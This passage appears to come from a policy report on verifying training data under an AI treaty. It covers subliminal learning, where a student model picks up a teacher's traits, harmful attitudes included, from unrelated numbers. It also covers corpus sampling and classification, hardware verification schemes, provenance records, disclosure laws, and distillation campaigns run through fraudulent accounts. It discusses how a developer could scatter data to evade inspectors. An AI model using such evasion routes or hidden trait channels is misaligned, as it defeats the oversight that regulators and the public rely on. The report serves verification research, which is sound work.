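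In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report an exception. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not in the required format and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, though its training data contained only numbers. Harmful attitudes passed to the student in the same way, and the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

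The transfer worked only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model, or from base models with matching starting weights. The reason is visible in a simple case. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher have weights $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, a small step away in the direction $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs, on whatever inputs the training set uses. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the student reduces the squared difference by one small step of gradient descent, its weights move in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's is

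$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2,$$

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways. The argument breaks down if the two start from unrelated weights, because $\Delta$ then no longer describes the difference between them.

The language-model experiments transferred preferences and attitudes, such as a liking for owls, which are very different from the ability to run experiments. Cloud and colleagues did transfer an ability in a toy setting, where a small image network learned to recognise many handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise. The effect should therefore not be ruled out for skills, but this result is not evidence that research ability transfers this way at any useful scale. Developers often generate synthetic data with their own earlier models,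 which may share a base with the new one. Reading such data may not reveal everything the new model would learn from it, so an inspector would also want to know which model generated it.

### Claude as a test case

Anthropic sells Claude as a general assistant and coding agent, and also uses it to help build the next Claude. If ordinary training data gave Claude the ability to do that work, the second premise is much harder to defend.

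Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI involvement in the company's AI research and development from AL0, no involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the model does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

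The scale comes from Epoch AI, which used it to rate more than sixty tasks in AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic applied it to internal records such as Slack messages, so the 26% is the company's assessment of its own records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports acknowledged difficulties, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems judge AI-generated work.

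Outside estimates of the contribution are all large, but they vary. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is as valuable as before, he calculated that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is generous, since agents can easily write more code than a task needs.

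According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR later attributed, with much uncertainty, about 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up in model development to the use of AI in research, and found that the company's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model made them up to twelve times faster.

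Anthropic's history supports the view that this ability grew out of ordinary programming. The company's *When AI builds itself* traces a progression from staff writing all the code themselves, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents editing entire files. Anthropic could also sell each of these advances to software companies.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check what Claude learned from. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August, and its monitors analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, so Anthropic evidently has access to a great deal of the material that would count as a signature. The index would be evidence for the second premise if Anthropic trained Claude on some of those records, and strong evidence against it if Anthropic used none of them. The published figures fit either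 case. They also fit a third possibility, that much of the rise came from better software around the model and from researchers getting used to delegating.

Anthropic is unlikely to volunteer the information that would settle this question. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Smaller developers have been more open, and IQuest-Q1, which helps to develop its own successors, is the better evidence that ordinary data can produce some of the ability.

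How far it can go is uncertain. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The remaining work presumably includes deciding which large run is worth its cost. A laboratory's private records contain many examples of such decisions, while published code and Kaggle competitions contain few. The second premise could therefore hold for full automation, the threshold Hendrycks and his co-authors chose, even if it fails for the engineering that assistants already do. But it could fail for full automation too if models learn such judgement through reinforcement learning or by running enough experiments themselves.

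## Measuring a corpus that inspectors can open

A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 200,000 years to read 36 trillion tokens, so even an inspector with access to every file has to sort the corpus with software and check samples of the result. This works well for large categories such as code, but it is much harder to do for the few hundred million tokens that can train a general model to do machine-learning engineering, even if the files are genuine and complete.

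### From an inventory to an estimate

The developer would first give the inspector an inventory that lists each training stage, its sources, their size in tokens and the number of passes over each. The inspector would then draw a random sample. To measure shares of the tokens processed in training, she should pick random tokens from the log of the data read during training and take the document that contains each one.

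A classifier, usually a small language model, would label each sampled document by subject and format. Both labels matter because a textbook chapter on training neural networks has the same subject as an agent's record of training one, but ordinary developers are much more likely to have the chapter.

The classifier will make mistakes, and for a large category the inspector can correct the total. Suppose it recognises a fraction $r$ of the category's material (its recall) and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of everything else (its false-positive rate). If the true share is $s$, the flagged share is

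$$q = rs + f(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

With a recall of 95%, a false-positive rate of 2% and 12% of the sample flagged, the true share is about 10.8%.

People have to label some documents by hand to estimate $r$ and $f$. They should also read the documents that the classifier is unsure about and a random sample of the rest, because the classifier can be wrong even when its confidence score is high.

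### How well classifiers label web pages

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes Essential AI's collection of 24 trillion tokens of web text. A classifier with half a billion weights labelled all 23.6 billion documents in 12 categories, including subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. The job took about a week on 512 graphics processors. At that speed, labelling 36 trillion tokens would take less than two weeks, so an inspectorate could feasibly label a whole corpus.

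The subject labels work like library shelf marks, with 5 for science, 51 for mathematics and 512 for algebra. Essential AI compared them with labels from two larger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a version of Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is how often two labellers agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. On randomly chosen pages, kappa was 0.88 for the first digit, 0.81 for two digits and 0.63 for three. The test was also lenient, since each labeller could give two labels and a single match counted as agreement. The Dewey library system, on which the labels are modelled, puts machine learning at 006.31, two digits finer than the level at which agreement had already dropped to 0.63.

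The classifier did better at finding broad subjects. It recognised 97.1% of pages from 30 hand-picked programming sites and 97.6% of pages from 42 hand-picked mathematics sites. A simpler classifier, tested on an earlier sample, found only 25.2% of the programming pages, so a poor classifier could miss most of a category. But pages from specialist sites are easy to classify, and these figures don't directly measure false positives. The mathematics label covered only 0.52% of all pages, so the classifier can't have wrongly applied it to much more than half a per cent of the pages on other subjects.

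*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, and found that topic and format were nearly independent. When software grouped similar pages, the groups matched topic much more closely than format. An inspector who relied on such groups might find an agent's experiment logs grouped with textbooks on the same subject.

The classifiers matched the labels of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, on 93.5% of pages for topic and 91.8% for format. For the worst categories, the figures were 87.1% and 80.5%. The test excluded harder pages because it covered only those that Llama labeled with at least 75% confidence, which were 86% of pages for topic and 79% for format. Format accuracy fell to 88.9% when the classifier couldn't see the page's web address, which is relevant to agentic trajectories because they don't have one.

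Language models produced the reference labels in both projects, so these figures would not reveal errors that the models share. The categories are also too coarse. Wettig and colleagues put algorithms and coding under software development and source code under documentation, and they have no format for agentic trajectories.

An inspectorate could write its own categories using their method. They drafted definitions in plain English, had Llama apply them to sample pages, and reworded or merged the categories it had trouble applying. They trained the small classifiers on Llama's labels. They suggest the same method could split a broad category into finer ones, such as "agent trains a language model".

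The boundaries between some subjects would still depend on definitions. Other researchers built FineMath 3+, a public dataset, for mathematics, but Essential AI's classifier labelled only 61.9% of its documents as mathematics. Many of the rest were physics or economics. A legal limit on a subject's share would therefore have to name the classifier as well as the tokenizer.

### Finding a few parts per million

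MLExpert's specialised trajectories would make up about 8.4 parts per million of a 36-trillion-token corpus. If a component has share $s$, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-s)^n$, or approximately $e^{-ns}$. For a 95% chance of drawing it at least once, the inspector needs

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{s} \approx \frac{3}{s},$$

which is about 360,000 draws for 8.4 parts per million. On average, three of them would land in the trajectories.

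Labelling the sample is quick. Essential AI's classifier processed about 70 web pages a second on one graphics processor, so it would finish 360,000 in an hour and a half. The 32-billion-weight model that produced its training labels processed 1.4 a second and would take three days. Long trajectories would slow both down, but inspectors would clearly have time to run a good classifier on a sample.

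A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 360 ordinary documents in the sample along with the three that belong to the category, or 120 false flags for each true one. That rate is an assumption, and the actual rate may be higher for a category this narrow. At 1%, there would be about 1,200 false flags for each true one.

The correction formula can't produce a useful estimate here. The flagged share would be 0.1% from mistakes plus less than 0.001% from real trajectories, so the inspector would have to know the false-positive rate to within a few parts per million to separate them. People would have to check about 130 million ordinary documents to reduce the standard error to a third of the share she is looking for.

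People can, however, read all 360 flagged documents in 60 hours, at ten minutes each, and a stronger language model could first remove the obvious mistakes. A ratio of 120 to 1 is therefore only a nuisance in a sample of this size, provided nobody treats a flag as an accusation.

Scanning the whole corpus would avoid an unlucky sample but give inspectors far more to read. If its documents average about 1,000 tokens, as Essential-Web's do, there are roughly 35 billion of them. The same classifier would flag 35 million by mistake. MLExpert's specialised stage had 5,539 records, so there would be over 6,000 false flags for each real record. The ratio is so much worse because the records are long, so they make up a much smaller share of the corpus's documents than of its tokens.

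If the search finds nothing, the inspector also has to know that the classifier could detect the material. Reading unflagged documents is a weak check. If people read 3,000 of them and find no trajectories, they can say with 95% confidence only that missed trajectories make up less than 0.1% of the corpus, and that limit is more than 100 times the share at issue. A better check is to plant known trajectories in a copy of the sample and count how many the classifier finds. If it finds half, the inspector needs twice as many draws.

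### Checking each stage separately

The search is much easier if the material is in a small stage that the inspector samples separately. The following cases use the same 302 million tokens and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The two middle stages are hypothetical.

| Where the trajectories are | Their share | Draws for 95% confidence | False flags for each true one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere in 36 trillion tokens | 0.00084% | about 360,000 | 120 |
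| A mid-training stage of 500 billion tokens | 0.06% | about 5,000 | 1.7 |
| A fine-tuning set of 5 billion tokens | 6% | about 50 | 0.02 |
| A stage of their own, as in MLExpert | about 90% of records | 2 | almost none |

Developers usually put trajectories in the later and smaller stages, so inspectors should look there first. This takes fewer draws only because the inspector knows where to look. Suppose a developer ran all its training as one continuous stage, and the inspector divided the log into 3,600 blocks of 10 billion tokens. If all the trajectories were in one block, they would make up 3% of it, and 100 draws from that block would probably include at least one. But she wouldn't know which block to check, so she would have to make 100 draws from each, which is again 360,000 draws in total.

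A developer who wanted to hide the trajectories could scatter them through pretraining. This might weaken the model, since MLExpert's gain came from concentrating such data at the end of training, but how much is unclear. The inspector should at least set the stage boundaries herself from the training log, because the developer can call any stretch of training a stage.

### Reading data that has to stay secret

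Developers treat data mixtures as trade secrets, and a military project's corpus might contain state secrets. Sampling protects the text much better than the mixture. If each of 360,000 draws exposed 1,000 tokens, the inspector would see only a hundred-thousandth of the corpus. But if a quarter of the corpus were code, the same sample would reveal that share to within 0.14 percentage points. To protect the mixture, the labels for ordinary categories would therefore have to stay secret too.

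Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested using AI inspectors that report only a verdict. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes where such an inspector could run. The developer's data centre would issue cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the contents of a file without revealing them. The developer would later send the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected and continued to monitor. Software there would confirm that the files matched the commitments, run the inspector's tests, release the result and delete the data.

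The neutral centre would use confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see in full. Some recent AI chips already on sale, including Nvidia's H100, have this feature. Harack and colleagues know of no complete system that meets their standard, but they think inspectors could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

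Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that rival states would trust commercial chips this far, because a vendor would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments and pressure from its own. He proposes fitting simple devices to the data centre's network cables instead. They would record the traffic and send the inspector only its hashes, which serve as commitments. The inspector could later pick hashes at random and require the developer to enter the underlying data into an isolated evaluation room, where computers from both sides would repeat each other's calculations. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Engineers could in principle build it from existing parts, but the draft describes only a design, which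 he published to attract criticism.

A third proposal puts the monitor in the same device as the AI chip. *Part III* of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that would produce checkable claims about what the chip had done. Existing open-source security projects could supply some parts, but states would still have to agree on a design and oversee the factories. By the same sampling arithmetic, inspectors who tested one in every 1,000 devices would have a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised devices and a 95% chance of catching one with 3,000. Harack and colleagues expect new features on AI chips to take years, whereas separate network devices might take only months of concentrated work.

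All three kinds of hardware would help show which data a computation used, and the first two would also keep that data private. None would make a classifier more accurate, so inspectors could still get a wrong result from a perfectly secure data centre.

Even yes-or-no verdicts can reveal a developer's data mix. If the inspector may ask whether computer code is above 50% of the corpus, then above 25% or 75%, and so on, seven answers are enough to find its share to within one percentage point, so the parties would have to agree on the questions in advance. The developer would also want to review the inspector's software, but a developer who could run the classifier freely might rewrite its records until they passed. Harack and colleagues therefore want the system to be open to both sides and the test content to remain secret.

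Someone would still have to read the documents that the classifier flagged. Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors into the neutral centre, with each judgement leaving the building as a single bit. They doubt that people could add much to what their tools find in a very large dataset. That may be true of the whole corpus, but people could add a good deal to a verdict on 360 flagged documents. The greater difficulty is that nobody can wipe an assessor's memory. Harack and colleagues suggest barring assessors from jobs at leading AI companies for some years or, in extreme cases, having them live in isolation.

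Such conditions would make it even harder to recruit inspectors. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared inspection arrangements across 33 arms-control treaties. They estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI inspection methods to need continuous revision, because capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. For example, a classifier trained on last year's research records might not recognise this year's.

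### The cost of false alarms

Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation. A failed check might mean cheating, but it might also come from a random hardware error or from software misjudging an unusual case. He expects his system to screen millions of computations a day, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, every million checks would raise 1,000 false alarms. But if inspectors ignored failed checks, a cheating developer could pass off a real violation as a malfunction.

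This objection is strongest against a system in which the AI inspector's verdict is final. It has less force when a flag only triggers a closer look, as in a hospital screening programme. Suppose a second, independent test clears 99% of the false alarms, leaving ten a day for people to examine. The second test would add little if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first. For example, two language models trained on similar text may both mistake a public archive of supercomputer logs for a laboratory's private records.

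Cankaya asks the parties to test the system before using it, learn its typical false alarms, and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end with a finding of error or malice. For a corpus, the first step might be a stronger classifier, the second a human assessor, and the third an explanation from the developer of where the documents came from. The inspectorate would also have to publish its error rates from realistic trials. The accuracy figures for Essential-Web and WebOrganizer, Wettig and colleagues' system, come from ordinary web pages, which were not written to deceive a treaty inspector.

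### Data generated during training

Inspectors cannot open a complete corpus before a reinforcement learning run, because the model generates most of the text as it attempts its tasks. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors deciding whether to approve a large run of this kind could therefore check only the starting model, the tasks and the scoring programs.

Yang and colleagues used fewer than 6,000 tasks, few enough that a language model could read them all and people could spot-check them. Inspectors would also have to read the scoring programs, because a task called "make this program faster" might be ordinary software engineering, or it might reward the model for speeding up the training of language models.

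Counting tokens is a poor way to measure what the model practised. In one common method, the training program makes several attempts $y_i$ at a task and compares each reward $R_i$ with the average $\bar{R}$ for that task. It then changes the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i).$$

If every attempt at a task gets the same reward, their contributions to the update sum to zero and the model learns nothing from them, however much text they contain. Suppose a run has 9,000 software tasks and 1,000 machine-learning tasks, with equally long attempts at each. Machine-learning tasks make up 10% of the text. But if all of them and only 2,000 of the software tasks produce a mix of good and bad attempts, machine learning makes up a third of the text that changes the model. An inspector would need the rewards as well as the transcripts to calculate that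 share.

The developer could save every transcript for the inspector. A run with 10,000 tasks, 64 attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt produces 32 billion tokens, which would fit on a laptop at four bytes a token. But the developer would have to commit to the transcripts during the run. The model's output is sampled partly at random and its weights keep changing, so repeating the run would normally produce different text. Cankaya's network devices could supply these commitments, and inspectors could then sample the transcripts as they would any other corpus.

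When an agent uses outside tools such as internet search during training, some of what it reads comes from computers that the inspectors don't monitor. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't verify such a computation by itself. The developer could save the pages the agent received, but a website could also send the agent new tasks or another model's advice during the run, after the inspectors had approved the original task list.

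## Records of where training data came from

An inspector can learn what the text in a corpus is about by classifying it, but not how the developer got it. An agent's record of debugging a training run might have come from a public dataset or from the laboratory's own servers. To tell these cases apart, an inspector needs the data's provenance, which is the documented origin of each dataset and its path into the training set.

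### What a provenance record contains

A full record has at least six entries for each dataset. The examples here describe an imaginary set of agentic trajectories.

| Entry | Invented example | What an auditor could compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Agents running on the developer's own machines | The machines' job logs |
| Date | March to May 2026 | Release dates of software that appears in the text |
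| Licence or contract | A vendor supplied the tasks | The vendor's copy of the contract |
| Processing steps | 40,000 runs collected, 22,000 failures and 1,000 duplicates removed | The result of running the same filter again |
| Version | Third version, 17,000 runs | The file named in the training configuration |
| Stage of use | Mid-training, four passes | The training log |

The counts have to balance, as in a set of accounts:

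$$n_{\text{used}} = n_{\text{collected}} + n_{\text{added}} - n_{\text{removed}}.$$

If the record lists 17,000 runs but the training log contains 19,000, the other 2,000 came from unrecorded sources. Dates provide another check, because a trajectory that uses software released in June can't belong to a collection that ended in May.

Neither check would find a dataset that has no record, or a second training run on the same files. To find these, an auditor needs evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as a vendor's invoice or a rival company's server logs.

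### Errors in public records

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported what was then the most extensive known public audit of this kind. Lawyers and machine-learning researchers traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 popular collections, from when each was first collected through every repackaging. They recorded each dataset's original source, creators, licence, languages, tasks and topics.

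More than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, were unspecified. The team compared the licences that Hugging Face did list with those the datasets' creators had chosen. In 66% of the cases analysed, the two belonged to different categories of permitted use, and Hugging Face's was often more permissive. The team reduced the unspecified share from over 72% to 30% by searching papers and code repositories for the creators' own terms.

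These error rates concern legal terms, not the subject or origin of the text, so they don't measure how often records would mislead an inspector about AI research. But a licence is one of the easier entries to copy correctly, and the people who copied these had no treaty-related reason to falsify them. Gaps and mistakes must therefore be common in honest developers' records too, so finding some would be weak evidence of concealment.

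A single name can also cover many datasets. The Flan Collection, for example, contains 450 datasets and 9.8 million dialogues. Mahari and colleagues complain that developers treat such collections as single objects and lose track of what went into them. An inventory entry that read only "Flan Collection" would be accurate, but an inspector would learn very little from it.

The audit's topic labels have a similar weakness. GPT-4 read a sample of 100 examples from each dataset and named up to ten topics. If 1% of a dataset concerned machine-learning research, there would be about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that the sample included none of it. The labels are good enough for a catalogue, but an inspector would still have to search the data.

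### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. The European Commission issued a six-page template for the summary in July 2025. Developers identify themselves and the model in the first section, and give broad information about the types of data. They describe their sources in the second section, divided into public datasets, private datasets, material gathered from websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. In the third, they explain how they respected copyright holders' objections to data mining and removed illegal content.

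*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 checks. It scores each applicable check 0, 0.5 or 1, weights the scores by importance, and combines them into one score for transparency and one for usefulness. It reports finding four summaries by January 2026, along with a similar document for Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary.

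| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

A high score means that the developer filled in the form well, not that it revealed much about the data. Bria has the second-highest usefulness score in the table, but it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little disclosure. The evaluators also had no corpus to compare the documents with.

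A search for the training data summaries required by the EU AI Act found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers had still published no summaries. They suspected that the companies were exploiting a gap in the law, which required summaries for new models from August 2025 but did not let the European Commission enforce this until August 2026. Models released before the requirement began have until August 2027. It is unclear which leading developers have complied since enforcement started.

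Even an excellent summary would probably not reveal a research-oriented mixture, because the template sorts data mainly by how the developer obtained it. A laboratory's experiment logs might appear only as a line under "other" sources. Developers can add detail in an optional comment field, which SpeakLeash used to explain that Bielik's data came from Polish and EU law and administration, but a developer with something to hide would leave that field empty.

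The section on synthetic data is more promising because developers use it to name the models that generated the data, listing those on the market separately from those that are not. An inspector could learn from it that a developer had distilled a rival's model or trained on the output of its own unreleased model, and would then know which files to ask for first.

The summaries also describe one model at a time, but many developers build on a model that someone else trained. Hugging Face's summary gave no details of the earlier model behind SmolLM3, and Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure what the law requires when the base model has no summary. For a research agent made by fine-tuning, an inspector would need the records of every earlier model in the chain.

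### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, how it processed them, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law applies to systems released since 2022, including free ones. It sets no penalties, but the state could probably sue under its general unfair competition law.

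One topic developers have to cover is what the datasets do for the system, which comes close to stating what they intend the system to do. But a truthful answer could be as general as "improving coding and reasoning", which would be equally accurate for an office assistant and an automated researcher.

OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. If the company would publish the same disclosure whether or not it meant one of its models to automate AI research, the disclosure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change an inspector's estimate of that intent.

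xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law. It argues that California is violating the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, that the statute is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. He found that xAI's reliance on generalisations and hypotheticals made it hard to conclude that the company was likely to win, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

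xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of the company and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them also asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty to disclose remained in force.

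A win for xAI could affect laws that cover far more than training data. The Institute for Law & AI warns that xAI's arguments would call into question two broader AI transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeal ruling could undermine such laws even if the company, now called SpaceXAI, loses.

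xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. If so, inspectors could also learn something about a developer's strategy from a detailed list of sources. California defends the law partly by saying that it requires only high-level descriptions. That limit makes the law easier to uphold but less useful for inspection.

More fundamentally, both laws apply only to products. The European law covers models placed on the market, and the Californian law covers systems available to the public. A company that kept a research agent for its own use might never have to describe the agent's training data under either law. California also exempts military and national security systems made only for the federal government, so its law would not cover a secret federal project of that kind either.

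Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why the developer included it, and that documentation written afterwards turns a messy series of decisions into a tidy story. He wants developers to disclose the decisions themselves. He is concerned with bias and copyright, but the objection is at least as strong for an inspector trying to work out which capabilities a developer intended. For example, a note proposing to train on failed experiments "so the model learns when to stop a run" would be better evidence than any summary published months later.

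### Inspection under court supervision

Copyright suits have gone further than either law, because they let a developer's opponents search the data itself. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it agreed that the authors' lawyers and experts could examine training data at the company's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones and computers outside. They could take notes but not copy the data.

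In a separate case, OpenAI gave *The New York Times* and other newspapers access to virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, on which they could search for their articles. In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results stored on one of the machines, after the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not their names or folder structure. The lawyers said that without these they could not use the files to determine where OpenAI had used the articles to build its models. They had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied losing evidence and blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

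Most of what the newspapers lost was provenance information. The text of an article proves that the developer had a copy, but the newspapers needed its location in the files to connect it to a particular model. A treaty inspectorate could have the same problem, so it should keep its own search results somewhere the developer can't alter or delete them.

The newspapers also had an easier search than a treaty inspector would. They owned the originals and could look for matching passages. An inspector looking for AI research would have no list of documents to match, so she would have to rely on a classifier, which would make errors. The newspapers searched for weeks under a judge who could punish obstruction, and few governments would give a foreign inspectorate that power over their own projects.

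Internal documents have revealed at least as much as the data. In a suit against Meta, the plaintiffs obtained messages in which employees discussed training on books from LibGen, a large pirate library. In June 2025, a federal judge in a suit against Anthropic described how the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, bought and scanned millions of printed ones, and kept them in a central library from which it selected subsets for training. He ruled that training on the books was lawful but that building the library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

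These cases established where books came from and, to some extent, why the companies wanted them. They did not require anyone to measure what share of a corpus had a given purpose. They have also given developers a strong incentive to disclose less. Orr blames copyright litigation for part of the secrecy about training data, since a candid list of sources could help future plaintiffs.

### Purchases and commissioned work

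When a developer buys data, the vendor keeps the order, the invoice and usually a copy of what it delivered. An order for commissioned work is written before the data exists, so it also has to describe what the developer wants. An order for "500 programming exercises" fits almost any coding product, but it is much harder to see why a coding product would need experienced researchers to explain, step by step, why they would abandon a large training run.

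The buyer might still be a company that sells tools to AI laboratories, so the inspector would have to compare the order with the declared product. She would also need access to the vendor, which may be in another country or have promised confidentiality.

A developer that does the work itself leaves no purchase records. A large laboratory already employs people who decide when to abandon training runs, and it can ask them to write the explanations. Purchase records are therefore more likely to reveal a project with little research experience than one run by a leading company.

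### Queries to rival models

When a developer distills a rival's model, the rival's servers keep records that the developer cannot edit, including the text of every question. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude by generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) extended the accusation to seven companies.

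| Company | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million | Agentic tasks, software engineering, kernel development, long tasks |
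| Zhipu | September | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, grading and cleaning of training data, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | September | Over 400,000 | Improved versions of users' conversations and coding sessions |

The September report also attributed over 23 million further exchanges to Moonshot and 12.1 million to DeepSeek. Most of what the companies sought would help sell a coding agent. Kernel development probably means writing the low-level programs that make training and running models faster on AI chips. If so, it is the closest of the capabilities they sought to AI research.

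Anthropic treats Alibaba's use of Claude for its own research as a separate matter. It says Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for developing models, create reinforcement learning environments and advance research on model architecture. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. This is evidence that the companies used AI for AI research, but they could do that without training their own models for it.

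Anthropic, which made the accusations, competes with the companies it accuses and supports restricting chip exports to China, and nobody outside Anthropic can check its logs. The American government has made similar claims. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The three agencies say that Moonshot used American models to improve its Kimi models in software engineering and mathematics, among other things, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the American accusations groundless. Alibaba did not immediately respond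 to a request for comment on Anthropic's report, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

If several ordinary commercial developers run large distillation campaigns, such a campaign is weak evidence that a company wants to automate AI research. The subject of the questions could be more informative, but the relevant questions might be a tiny share of the total. MLExpert's specialised stage used about 302 million tokens. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), a developer could collect that much in 151,000 exchanges, which would take a little over an hour at the peak rate of nearly three million a day that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. A provider might notice a collection of that size on its own, since DeepSeek's first reported campaign was about as large. But if it were mixed into 151 million other exchanges,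 it would be 0.1% of the total, and the provider would have to search for it by subject.

A provider may also be unable to tell who received the answers. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax allegedly ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns partly through network addresses and account details, with some corroboration from other companies. A treaty inspectorate, however, would need several competing providers to share such records routinely.

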